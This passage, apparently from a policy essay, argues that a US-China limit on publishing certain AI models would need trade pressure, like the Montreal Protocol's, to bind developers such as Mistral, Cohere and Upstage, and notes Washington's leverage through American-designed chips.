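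An agreement between the United States and China wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. Mistral is French, Cohere is Canadian and Upstage is South Korean, so their governments would have to join or yield to pressure. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined. China already promises easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes an academic article by Zhang Huibin that is explicit about the conditions attached to the open models China offers other countries. Washington and Beijing currently use such favours to win allies from each other. Under a joint limit, they could withhold them from countries that let developers ignore it. Washington has more leverage, because a French or Korean developer that published a forbidden model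 would still need American-designed chips to train the next one.
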